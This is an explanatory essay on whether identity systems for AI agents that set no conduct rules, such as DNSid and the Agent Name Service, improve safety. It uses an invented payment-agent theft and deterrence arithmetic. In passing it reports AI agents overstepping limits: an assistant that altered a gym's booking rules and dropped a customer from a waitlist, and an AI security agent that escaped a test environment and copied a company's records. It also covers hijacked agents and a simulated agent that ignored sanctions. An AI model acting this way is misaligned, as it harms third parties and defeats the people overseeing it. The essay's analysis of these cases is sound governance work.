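# Do identity systems for AI agents help or hinder safety when they set no behavioral standards?

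## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step supervision. Companies and standards bodies are building identity systems for these agents, so that strangers can check which agent they are dealing with and which person or organization is behind it. Several of these systems have no rules about conduct, by design. They register any agent whose owner meets the technical requirements, much as domain name sellers will sell to nearly anyone, and leave others to judge whether to trust the agent. People disagree about whether this makes agents safer, and the answer depends a good deal on circumstances.

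### A payment agent

In an invented case, a manufacturing firm receives a message from an AI agent it has never dealt with. The agent offers, for a small fee, to read the invoices from the firm's suppliers, match them to orders and pay them when they fall due. The firm's software confirms that the signature on the message is genuine, that the agent's identity is current, and that a company is on record as its owner. The firm gives the agent access to a payment account. For three weeks the agent pays the suppliers. In the fourth week it replaces the bank details of several suppliers and sends their money to the new accounts.

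The firm had learned from the identity check that the message came from whoever held a particular secret key, and that a record listed a particular company as the owner. It had learned nothing about whether the company was honest or the agent was any good at paying bills, though it may well have felt that it knew more than it did.

The check is more useful after the theft. The firm can show its bank, or a court, that the fraudulent instructions carried the agent's signature. It can trace the signature to the company on record and demand the money back. The operator of the identity system can withdraw the agent's identity, and other firms that look it up will then turn the agent away. All of this assumes that the record is accurate. If the company is a shell with a rented address, the firm can trace the signature no further than that address.

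It also matters why the money went to the wrong place. The owner may be a thief, an honest company with a faulty agent, or the victim of an outsider who has taken over the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a scenario like the third. A company gives its own procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's powers, changes contracts and approves payments. Because every step happens under a trusted agent's identity, the logs look legitimate and the company notices late. The procurement agent belongs to the company and the payment agent does not, but in both cases a genuine identity can make a hijacked agent harder to spot. The agencies still recommend giving every agent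 its own cryptographic identity and refusing any agent missing from a trusted registry, along with narrow permissions and constant monitoring.

### Four questions that people run together

An *identity layer* is shared infrastructure that lets anyone check which agent they are dealing with and who stands behind it. A *relying party* uses an identity check to decide how to treat somebody, as the firm does in the payment case. The *accountable entity* is the person or organization answerable for the agent, which in that case is the company on record. A *behavioral standard* is a rule about what an agent or its owner may do, with some way of checking or enforcing it. For example, a standard could forbid payment agents from changing a supplier's bank details without a human's confirmation, and have an auditor who tests for this and can expel offenders. A *neutral identity layer* sets no behavioral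 standard, though it may still be strict about technical matters.

| Question | Usual term | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | Identification | The agent gives an identifier, and the record under it names a company |
| Is it really them? | Authentication | The signature fits the key on record |
| What may it do? | Authorization | The firm lets it send payments from one account |
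| Does it behave well? | Conduct | Nobody looked |

Engineers distinguish at least identification, authentication and authorization. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list separate questions about each, and more about auditing, the keeping of reliable records of what an agent did. The digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software sent a request reveals remarkably little about whether to allow it. Conversely, an agent can sometimes prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it.

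Authorization rules can limit what an agent does even when nobody can identify it. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) advises them to check who sent an agent and what its user allowed, and then to apply their own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. These limits matter because some agents will arrive through a customer's ordinary browser session with no evidence of identity. In the payment case, a rule that someone must telephone the supplier before any change of bank details would probably have stopped the theft, whoever owned the agent.

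Some definitions of identity are broader than others. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes delegated authority in the identity layer but does not treat identity as a claim that the agent is reliable. *AI Identity* (2026) goes much further and proposes treating identity as a running estimate of how well an agent's declared identity and purpose match its observed actions. On that view, an agent is safe if its score is high and stable, and a valid credential is not enough. This definition covers conduct, but it requires somebody to watch the agent and keep the score. It also might not have protected the firm, because after three weeks of faultless payments the agent's score would have been excellent on the morning of the theft.

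### Keys, certificates and revocation

Identity systems for websites, software and agents mostly rest on *key pairs*. A key pair is two very large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to everyone. To sign a message, the owner's software runs the message and the private key through a calculation that produces a *digital signature*. Anyone with the public key can run a matching calculation to check that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the message since. If someone changes one digit of a bank account number in the message, the check fails. Ordinary computers have no practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

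A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed, so a thief who copies the key can sign as the owner. Signing still improves on API keys, the fixed password-like strings many agents carry today, partly because a private key can stay on one machine. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that API keys don't prove identity, since anyone who obtains a copy can use it, and that agents expose them by carrying them across networks and tools.

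A public key is a number that doesn't by itself identify its owner. A *certificate* is a signed digital statement that the key belongs to a named party. Companies and nonprofits called certificate authorities sign the certificates for websites, and browser makers decide which authorities their browsers will accept. For the most common website certificate, the authority confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name, for instance by asking the applicant to post a particular code there. Software can complete the whole process in minutes, often for free. For an *extended-validation (EV) certificate*, the authority also checks that a real legal entity controls the site. Neither process examines how the applicant treats customers. *Attestation* uses the same mathematics more narrowly, to prove that a displayed claim, such as an identity label on an agent's profile, is genuine.

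Every certificate has an expiry date, but the issuer can publicly withdraw it sooner, which is called *revocation*. The issuer publishes a list of revoked certificates or answers queries about single ones, so any relying party that checks will see that the certificate is no longer valid. Some relying parties don't check, and others run software that accepts the certificate when it can't reach the list. Revocation also doesn't recover money that has already left the account, and it can't by itself keep the same owner from returning next week with a new key under another name. Security researchers use the term *Sybil identities* for multiple identities that one party controls while posing as many parties. If a new identity costs pennies, losing one to revocation is only a small penalty.

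Issuers revoke identities only for the reasons in their rules. Suppose the rules of a neutral identity layer cover only stolen keys and false ownership records. The payment agent's key was never stolen, and its ownership record may be true. Its identity could therefore stay valid after the theft, and the next firm to check it would again find nothing wrong.

### Domain names

Many identity systems attach a key to a domain name, such as example.com, because names are easier to recognize than numbers and the domain name system already exists to look them up. This system is a distributed directory. A computer looks up a name and gets back the records that the name's holder has published, which usually include a website's network address and can also include a public key. Whoever controls the name controls the records. When the firm receives a signed message from an agent, it can fetch the public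 key from the directory and use it to check the signature. This confirms that the message came from an agent whose key the name's holder had published.

Each domain ending, such as .com or .org, has one *registry*, which runs the database of all names under that ending. People usually buy names from a *registrar*, a company that takes the buyer's contact details and passes the registration on to the registry. The buyer is the *registrant*. A nonprofit called ICANN sets contract terms for the registries and registrars of .com and most other general endings, while country endings such as .uk largely follow their own rules.

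A registrar or registry can suspend a domain name, which a certificate authority cannot do. The directory then stops resolving the name, and anything that depends on it, including an agent's published key, soon becomes unreachable. But a working domain name shows only that somebody registered it and that nobody has suspended it yet. The registrant's contact details may be false, and they are often hidden from the public. In the payment case, tracing the stolen money to a person means going from the signature to the key, then to the domain name, and then to the registrant's details or a company record, and the trace is only as reliable as the least reliable of these steps.

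### Why the question is live in 2026

Most AI agents still work inside one company's systems, where the company knows its own agents. Firms now want their agents to deal with other firms' agents on the open web, but they have no shared way to prove who owns an agent or answers for it, as The Next Web reports in *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. Innovation Labs, a division of the domain-name company Identity Digital, aims to supply one with its design, DNSid. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, is joining its advisory council. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) states that an agent needs an identifier that another organization can verify without prior contact, when no common authority stands above the two.

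*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel. Ordinary logs won't show which of the three agents went wrong, because they typically record that a payment went through without linking it to what the user wanted or who approved it. A name for each agent would help the user start asking what happened, but it would not reconstruct the chain of instructions.

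Officials in several countries have called for identity systems for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies, lists three uses for agent identifiers: letting counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and helping someone intervene when a system malfunctions or does harm. It also reports that Singapore's framework calls for identity management to establish who is accountable for each agent. It describes a proposal from China's internet regulator for a central platform where anyone can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certification, which is more than identity alone. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence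 community, said in August 2026 that a common identity system was the only way to succeed with agents inside government.

The NIST draft of February 2026 drew more than 600 formal responses, according to its co-author (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Its first project, however, covers agents within an enterprise and leaves for later external agents from untrusted sources, such as the payment agent.

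Internet engineers are also working on identifying agents. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, for a session on tracing who started an agent's action and under what authority. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session called AUDIT went ahead at its later meeting in San Francisco, where Flanagan found that identifying agents was a recurring theme. Some companies have not waited for a standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, so websites can confirm that the requests came from that agent.

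Agents sometimes misbehave for reasons other than a missing identity. On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the incident as a case of an agent reaching its user's goal by a route the user had not approved. A verified name might have helped the gym find someone to complain to, but it seems unlikely that it would have kept the other customer's place.

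### What would count as help or harm

Supporters argue that agents will do less harm, and investigators will stop them sooner, once anyone can find out who is responsible for them. Critics argue that a verified identity makes unvetted agents seem trustworthy, so people give them money and access they would have refused an anonymous stranger.

Early proposals put most weight on what happens after an incident. Without IDs, note Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, an investigator may not know whom to investigate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID allows action against the particular agents causing harm. Both points can be right while the critics are right as well, because they concern different quantities. Roughly,

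expected harm = *a* × *p* × *L*

where *a* is the number of firms that let an unknown agent in, *p* is the chance that such an agent goes wrong, and *L* is the average loss before someone stops it. An identity layer helps if it lowers *p*, by discouraging thieves or making owners more careful, or lowers *L*, by speeding up tracing and revocation. It does harm if it raises *a* among firms that take the identity check for a character reference.

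As a made-up example of how these trade off, suppose two firms in a hundred would admit the payment agent if it were anonymous, and ten would if its identity were verified. If *p* stays the same, faster tracing has to cut the average loss by more than four fifths before the identity layer reduces total harm. If the prospect of being found halves *p*, a cut of more than three fifths is enough. This calculation leaves out the good that honest agents do once firms admit them, which may be considerable.

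Nobody has measured these quantities for AI agents at scale. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical. Most of the evidence comes from websites, software publishers and telephone networks, which have used identity checks for much longer.

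## How current agent identity systems work and what they decline to judge

Two of the most prominent identity systems for agents, DNSid and the Agent Name Service (ANS), are still drafts. Both attach an agent's identity to a domain name. DNSid began in Identity Digital's Innovation Labs division, which became a separate company called Known in September 2026. Identity Digital is still an investor. The IETF has not adopted DNSid, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*. ANS originated at GoDaddy, a large domain registrar, and on 10 November became a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software.

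*Every Agent Needs a Name*, Alan Wallace's article in CircleID, describes the problem that both address. On 30 October 2026 an intruder copied a large number of records from a sales tool that staff use at WorkOS, which makes software for logins and identity checks. A week later the company announced that the intruder was an AI security agent that had got out of a researcher's test environment. WorkOS learned who owned the agent, and could match the evidence to its logs, only after the researcher read its first notice and wrote in. An identity layer would have shortened the search only if the agent had presented an identity and the sales tool had recorded it, and an agent that gets in by an unguarded route may never present one.

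### What a DNSid record contains

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, draft dated 29 June 2026) specifies a system meant to let a stranger find out which accountable entity is responsible for an agent, or was responsible at a past date, without relying on a central registry.

Suppose the payment agent from the invented case belongs to a company called Brightledger, which holds the domain name brightledger.example and names the agent pay.brightledger.example. Brightledger publishes one line of text in the domain name directory under _dnsid.pay.brightledger.example. If a relying party finds two such lines there, the check fails, so nobody has to choose between rival owners. The line begins with a version number and must include six more tags.

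| Tag | What it gives | In the payment agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| gi | The accountable entity, as a domain name | brightledger.example |
| ek | Where to find the entity's public key | A page under brightledger.example |
| ku | Where to find the agent's public key | A page at pay.brightledger.example |
| lr | Where to find the agent's entry in a log | The entry for the day Brightledger took the agent on |
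| su | Where to find the identity's current status | A page that reads ACTIVE |
| sg | The entity's signature over the rest of the record | Made with Brightledger's private key |

The record lists the accountable entity only as a domain name. It omits Brightledger's legal name and address, and the draft forbids putting such details in the record itself.

Brightledger signs the record and most entries in the log with its own key. The agent's software uses the other key to sign its daily messages, including payment instructions. A relying party must reject any record in which the two keys are the same. An outsider who steals the agent's key can impersonate the agent but can't rewrite the record that names its owner. Stealing Brightledger's key instead would let the outsider forge the record, but not sign payment instructions as the agent.

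The log begins with an *issuance event*, signed with both keys. Brightledger's signature stops a thief from attributing an agent to the company. The countersignature from the agent's key stops a company from claiming an agent that somebody else controls. Later entries record changes of the agent's key, revocation, planned retirement and any move to another log. Nobody should be able to alter or delete an entry once it is logged.

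The log matters because the domain name directory shows only current records. Suppose Brightledger lets its domain lapse six months after the theft and a florist buys it, so that a lookup now leads to the florist. The log would still show that the holder of a particular key accepted responsibility for the agent under that domain in March, which could be valuable evidence in court. An investigator would need the registrar's old records to learn which person or company held the domain at that time.

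### What the relying party checks

Before letting the payment agent near an account, the manufacturing firm's software would do roughly the following.

1. It looks up the text record and rejects it if a required tag is missing or empty.
2. It fetches the entity's public key from the address under "ek" and checks the signature on the record. A match shows that whoever holds that key signed exactly this content.
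3. It connects to the agent at the agent's own domain name and checks the ordinary website certificate there.
4. It fetches the issuance event from the log, checks both signatures, and confirms that the names and keys in it agree with the current record. If the agent's key has changed since, the software follows the logged changes from the old key to the new one.
5. It queries the status page. Only a recent answer of ACTIVE counts. If the page doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", and the software must not treat the identity as verified.
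6. For high-value or irreversible operations, it makes a further check that the log really contains the entries and shows no revocation. The firm decides which operations those are.

Two of these steps are weaker than they look. The domain name system has an optional extension called DNSSEC, which signs the directory's own answers. Ihsanullah recommends it but doesn't require it. If a domain lacks it, an attacker who can tamper with the answers can swap in a valid record that belongs to a different entity, and the signature check in step 2 will still succeed. The log has a more basic problem. The June draft lists the properties a log must have but defines no log format, and the planned register of formats starts out empty. Two strangers can therefore complete step 4 only if they happen to use the same format, even though the system is meant to let strangers deal with each other.

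Participation is also voluntary, so owners may decline to publish records and relying parties may decline to ask for them. The draft treats a missing record as an absence of information and warns against reading it as proof that nobody is accountable.

### Responsibility without legitimacy

If every check succeeds, the firm knows that the holder of brightledger.example has accepted responsibility for the agent and has not withdrawn that acceptance. The checks establish little else. Ihsanullah's draft lists DNSid's non-goals and calls them "explicit design decisions, not gaps". DNSid does not monitor agents' behavior or enforce rules about what they may do. It does not determine whether an accountable entity is "trustworthy, reputable, or legally qualified". A table of claims that a relying party might want to check marks "real-world legitimacy" as "Out of scope". The relying party has to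 settle that with its own policy, outside registries, or signed statements from third parties.

The same draft defines the accountable entity as the party that registered the agent, "bears responsibility for its behavior" and has authority to revoke it. This definition is consistent with the non-goals, which say that DNSid does not assess the agent's conduct or that party, if the record is a declaration that the owner makes about itself. Brightledger signs a statement that it answers for the agent, and will find it difficult to deny this later.

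The value of a declaration like that depends largely on who makes it. An internet draft can't create a legal duty, so a court would still have to decide under ordinary law whether Brightledger owes the firm anything. The signature will still verify if Brightledger is a shell with no assets or has been dissolved. The draft also separates accountability from control of the running agent, so the party on record need not be the one operating it.

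### An agent that answers for itself

DNSid allows a record to name the agent's own domain as the accountable entity. Ihsanullah calls such an identity self-accounted and uses one as the draft's first full example. To prevent agents from merely vouching for other agents, the draft requires the chain of accountability to end at the registrant of the "gi" domain, a real person or organization. The agent's own name can then be cheap or meaningless because accountability doesn't depend on it. But when the agent's name and the "gi" domain are the same, accountability depends entirely on that name.

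A thief could therefore buy a domain for a few dollars, generate two keys, sign the issuance event with both, and publish a status page that reads ACTIVE. Every step of the check would succeed. The two keys must differ, but one operator may hold both. In the draft's example, the key pages, status page and log are all hosted under the agent's own domain. A log must meet the same requirements wherever it is hosted, but a relying party might reasonably prefer one that is run independently of the agent's operator. The draft defers stricter identity requirements for accountable entities to future versions.

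The log offers some protection here. A new identity starts with an empty history, and Ihsanullah points out that relying parties can tell it apart from one with years of history. The firm could refuse any payment agent whose identity was less than a year old. This would stop a thief who needed to act quickly, but one willing to wait could register twenty names and hold them for a year, paying for twenty renewals.

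### Platforms and hidden owners

Many people will run their agents on somebody else's platform. The platform is then the accountable entity under DNSid, and its internal records have to show which user was behind which agent. Agentic Web News' *Who owns that AI agent?* (2026) pointed this out after an interview with Allie Kline, then interim head of Innovation Labs.

Suppose Brightledger is a platform with ten thousand customers, one of whom set up the payment agent. The firm benefits from having an established company to complain to, which probably holds the customer's billing details and may have money to pay a claim. But the thief's agent and the honest customers' agents all name the same accountable entity, so the check can't distinguish between them, and any good reputation the platform earned elsewhere attaches to all ten thousand customers. The platform's terms of service may also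 disclaim the responsibility that DNSid assigns to it.

Other owners will be hard to reach at all. Under the draft's design principle of "pseudonymity with pierceability", an agent can work under its domain name without exposing its owner to casual observers. Finding the owner may require help from a registrar or registry, or a legal order. An owner can keep its agents' identities separate by registering a domain for each one. A company may have an honest reason to do this, such as not wanting competitors to know which agents are bidding on its behalf. Separate domains also help a party that runs Sybil identities, because outsiders can't easily see that a hundred agents have one owner.

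This is hard to reconcile with the case Identity Digital (2026) made when it launched DNSid in April. The company described an agent that has permission to move $3,450 and instead starts a transfer of $345 million. Without durable ownership records, it warned, there might be "no immediate way to determine who is responsible". A DNSid record immediately gives the relying party a domain name. If the owner registered the domain privately, the relying party may learn the name of a person or company only weeks later, through a court order. By then the money has usually been transferred elsewhere. The example works best for a large company's own agent, registered under the company's well-known domain, because the owner was not hiding in the first place.

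### Who can revoke an identity

In the invented case, an operator of the identity system could withdraw the payment agent's identity after the theft. DNSid has no such operator. Only the accountable entity's key can sign a revocation, and the status page is the entity's declaration about itself. So the firm that lost the money can't revoke the agent's identity, and the draft gives it nowhere to file a complaint.

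Misconduct can be a ground for revocation, in a limited sense. Each revocation needs one of four reason codes: compromised key, policy violation, replacement, or end of operations. The draft doesn't specify whose policy must be violated. In practice, the owner decides what counts as a violation.

How well this works depends on why the agent went wrong. If Brightledger is honest and its agent is faulty, the company can revoke the identity as soon as it learns of the problem, and other firms will see the change when they next check. If an outsider has stolen the agent's key, Brightledger can still revoke the identity because revocation uses a separate key. If Brightledger itself is behind the wrongdoing, it can leave the status page at ACTIVE. It can also record a planned retirement, which under the draft does not by itself cast doubt on anything the agent signed earlier, and start again with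 a new name.

A status page can be out of date when one company is accountable for an agent that another company hosts. In the draft's example, a client company is accountable for a contractor's payroll agent, and the status page is on the contractor's domain. The client can record a revocation in the log while the contractor's page still reads ACTIVE. Ihsanullah advises relying parties to treat such a page as secondhand information and suggests that cautious ones compare it with the log.

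Even a correct revocation doesn't stop the agent from running. "DNSid does not enforce revocation," Ihsanullah writes, and each relying party decides how to respond. A registrar or registry could suspend the whole domain name, but it would act under its own contracts and abuse policies, not through DNSid.

### The Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside party that DNSid lacks, a *registration authority* that works somewhat like a notary. An owner submits a domain name, a version number for the agent's software, at least one address where the agent can be reached, and a request for a certificate. The authority confirms that the owner controls the domain, much as for an ordinary website certificate. The agent receives an ordinary website certificate for the domain and a second certificate, from a private certificate authority,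 that ties the domain to a particular version of the software. The registration authority then writes the registration into a *transparency log*, a public or shared record that can only be added to. Whenever the software changes, the owner is supposed to register a new version.

Relying parties choose how much to check. A Bronze check covers the website certificate. Silver also compares the certificate with a copy of its fingerprint in the domain name directory, and Gold also checks the log. These grades describe how thoroughly the relying party checked, not the agent itself, so two firms can reach different grades for the same agent, and a thief's agent can pass a Gold check.

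Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with a case similar to the invented one. A payment agent has orders to send $50,000 to another agent, which claims to be a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that looks like the supplier's and obtained a valid website certificate for it, so the payment agent can't tell the impostor from the supplier. Basic ANS registration may not fix this. The registration authority tests whether an applicant controls a domain, and the attacker does control the look-alike domain, so the attacker could register the false agent with ANS and pass all three grades.

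ANS would help if the payment agent already knew the supplier's real domain or required stronger evidence. Owners may add a Legal Entity Identifier (an international reference number for companies) or a certificate that names their organization, such as an extended-validation certificate. Both are optional because the designers wanted to keep the minimum for registration low. With the Legal Entity Identifier, ANS also handles hosted agents better than DNSid does, since a registration can identify the platform in one field and its customer in another.

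The registration authority answers the question "Who are you?" but "does not evaluate whether the agent is well-governed or well-behaved," Courtney and colleagues write. Their design leaves that to others. Auditors can attach reports on an owner's security practices, and scoring services can combine these with records of past transactions and disputes. In the invented case, a score might have spared a second firm if the first firm had reported the theft and the second had looked up the score. Registration requires none of this, so ANS is a neutral identity layer in the same sense as DNSid.

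In ANS, both the registration authority and an agent's owner can revoke a registration. The authority must do so when it detects that control of the domain has changed, and it also does so when an owner repeatedly fails to prove control. Owners can revoke when they shut an agent down. Independent monitors compare live records with the log and publish what they find, but they can't revoke anything. Misconduct is not a trigger, so theft by a payment agent would not itself trigger revocation if the owner kept control of the domain.

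The Agent Name Service (ANS) website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, states the system's limit: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do."

### What the launches promised

The announcements are worded less carefully. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to take on ANS, it promised "trusted identity" for AI agents. In the same release, Wei Chen, chief legal officer of the network company Infoblox, said ANS "turns DNS into a trust signal for agents". In November, the Linux Foundation called the system "a common foundation for trust".

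These phrases are defensible if "trusted" means that an identity is probably genuine. Both systems give that assurance to a relying party that runs the checks. But an executive choosing a payment agent could easily take "trusted identity" to mean that the identity's owner is trustworthy, a judgment that both specifications exclude.

Other claims are overstated rather than ambiguous. The June release stated that users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains "authentic and unchanged". But the April draft puts a person's authorization in a different kind of token from the agent's identity. Courtney and colleagues write that their mechanisms prove which version of the code an owner declared and when, but they list proof of what software is actually running as future work. An owner who changes the agent without registering a new version breaks the rules of ANS, but the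 agent's certificates stay valid.

Jared Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, repeated both claims in November. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) argues that ANS would help agents tell real services from impostors before they move money. This is plausible for Sine's example of an airline, whose proper domain a travel agent can know in advance. It is harder to see how ANS would help if a supplier bought a company's procurement agent, kept the software and the domain name, and nudged the agent toward the supplier's own products. ANS might detect the sale if the domain passed to a new registrant. But if the supplier bought the whole business that held the domain, the registrant could stay the same and the checks might find no change. The nudge would be visible only if the new owner registered it as a new version.

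DNSid's launch had similar tensions, although Identity Digital put its disclaimer in the same release. The company compared a DNSid to a birth certificate and stated that DNSid "does not authenticate agents or enforce run-time policy". To show the need for the product, it cited a survey in which one in five organizations had already had a security incident involving an AI agent. Of those organizations, 97 percent lacked proper access controls for AI. These findings are a good reason to adopt access controls, but DNSid doesn't supply them.

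The ANS website also shows an illustrative identity card for an agent at payments.example.com. The card has three check marks, for an identity bound to a domain, a current registration, and an authenticated key holder. All three captions are accurate, but the firm in the invented case could have seen the same marks on the morning of the theft.

### Who sells the names

Domain companies stand to gain if agents need domain names. Identity Digital operates the largest portfolio of domain endings, supports more than 28 million domains by its own count, and owns the registrar name.com. GoDaddy sells domains to the public. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a September article in the German newsletter Domain Brief, reports that Verisign, the registry for .com, has proposed two new kinds of directory record for finding agents. It also reports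 that Elliot Noss, a former head of the registrar Tucows, has a project called Groundmark.

The interest is visible in at least one technical recommendation. An owner can create any number of names under a domain it already holds, usually for free, and DNSid permits this. But Ihsanullah writes that governance and pseudonymity are "strongest" when each agent has a separately registered domain. Separate domains do keep one agent's problems from affecting the others, but a company with a thousand agents would have to pay a thousand registration fees a year.

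The companies that run the domain name system earn money on each registration, which is a reason to give more weight to their specifications than to their press releases. They also have little incentive to add conduct rules that would turn customers away. This doesn't make their designs wrong. They know the domain name system well and have the power to suspend names, which a newcomer would lack.

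An identity system can set no standards for an agent's conduct and still show how carefully the agent's operator was checked. According to Domain Brief, an identity service in Groundmark confirms the operator's details and must disclose its method. A relying party could then see whether the service consulted a company register or only sent an email.

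## The theoretical arguments: deterrence, neutrality and unearned trust

Knowing how carefully someone checked an agent's operator matters only if it changes what people do. Supporters of neutral identity layers expect agents' owners to become more careful, while critics expect relying parties to become less so. Designers add that an identity layer works best when it leaves standards of conduct to others. Each argument depends on premises about how people behave, and some of those premises are much weaker than others.

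### From identity to accountability

Two papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out most of the accountability argument. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The same system can behave very differently in two sessions because the users gave different instructions or an attacker has taken over one session. An ID for the whole system would therefore often be too coarse to help an investigator.

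The argument starts with attribution. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps on several companies' platforms, and each calls victims through a telephone service. If the service stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call, and each ID links to the agent that created it, the police can follow the links to the user. The police could also ask internet providers to trace the calls, so Chan and colleagues concede that the IDs might only save time in this case.

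An ID also helps people intervene. Suppose a recommendation agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with spam. Each forum can block the agent, but it can move on to another forum whose moderators don't know about the earlier trouble. With a common ID, several forums can report the same agent to the company that runs it, and the company can shut it down. Serial numbers similarly help manufacturers recall faulty products. The ID doesn't help if the company ignores the reports.

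Finally, some rules can be applied only if it is known who is behind an agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that a regulator that licenses agents for medical or financial work has to know which provider is behind an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) adds that a link between an agent and a legal person can be evidence that the agent made a contract on that person's behalf. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that monitoring can't replace this link, because the victim of an anonymous agent has nobody to sue, even if the victim has monitored everything the agent did.

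*AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, goes further and argues that no rules about agents' behavior are reliable without an identity layer underneath. That is too strong, since a spending cap also limits anonymous agents, but licenses, bans and lawsuits do require identification.

For any of this to work, someone has to judge conduct, though it need not be the operator of the identity layer. The forum has to recognize spam, the regulator has to write the licensing rules, and the police have to investigate the phone calls. Supporters of neutral identity layers are counting on these other parties to exist and to act.

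They are also counting on owners to identify their agents. Arbel and colleagues observe that even honest owners have a reason not to, because any agent may cause an accident that its owner then has to pay for. Chan and colleagues expect governments and large service providers to pressure owners into identifying their agents, for example by requiring an ID for large payments.

### When the threat of being found deters

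*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also expects attribution to discourage misuse before it happens. A standard model from the economics of crime gives the conditions. An owner who cares only about money will cheat if

*G* > *q* × *r* × *S*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *q* is the chance that someone traces the act to the owner, *r* is the chance that a traced owner actually pays a penalty, and *S* is the size of the penalty. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

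An identity layer can deter theft without setting a behavioral standard for agents, because the ordinary law against theft supplies the penalty. Suppose an owner can use an agent to steal $500 and would face $20,000 in fines and damages, but only one traced owner in ten ends up paying. If agents are anonymous and the chance of tracing is 5 percent, the expected penalty is $100 and the theft is profitable. If an identity layer raises the chance of tracing to 50 percent, the expected penalty rises to $1,000 and the theft is no longer profitable. The break-even point is a 25 percent chance of tracing.

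The result is very different for an owner whom the law can't reach and who can lose only an identity that costs $10 to replace.

| Case | Chance of tracing | Chance of a penalty once traced | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does a $500 theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous agent, owner within reach of the law | 5% | 10% | $20,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Identified agent, owner within reach of the law | 50% | 10% | $20,000 | $1,000 | No |
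| Identified agent, owner can lose only the identity | 50% | 100% | $10 | $5 | Yes |
| The same, with perfect tracing | 100% | 100% | $10 | $10 | Yes |

Better attribution makes no practical difference in the last two rows, because it only raises the chance of a penalty that is far smaller than the gain. These rows also slightly overstate how well neutral identity layers deter theft, since they assume that a traced thief always loses the identity, whereas under DNSid only the thief could revoke it.

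Many owners will fall between these cases. Arbel and colleagues point out that an owner may be abroad, dead, penniless or hard to find. A victim who has lost $500 may also decide that a lawyer costs too much. These obstacles all lower *r*, and an identity layer does little about them, though it raises *q*.

Doubt about who was responsible can also lower *r*. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers. After an attack, the defender gets an unreliable clue about the culprit and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of a case called Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the attackers might have been rogue Chinese civilians or another country that had disguised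 its tracks. In the same article, Baliga concludes that getting better at identifying attackers isn't enough.

Mistaken attribution weakens deterrence in another way. A penalty deters theft only to the extent that stealing makes the penalty more likely. Suppose 5 percent of thieves end up paying the $20,000 penalty, but 3 percent of honest owners do too, because criminals have stolen their agents' keys. Stealing then raises the expected penalty by only 2 percent of $20,000, or $400, so the $500 theft is profitable again. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on forgeable IDs could accuse innocent users, some of whom would lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault.

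### Owners and agents respond differently

The deterrence model applies to owners but may not apply to agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes and receive sanctions for them. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

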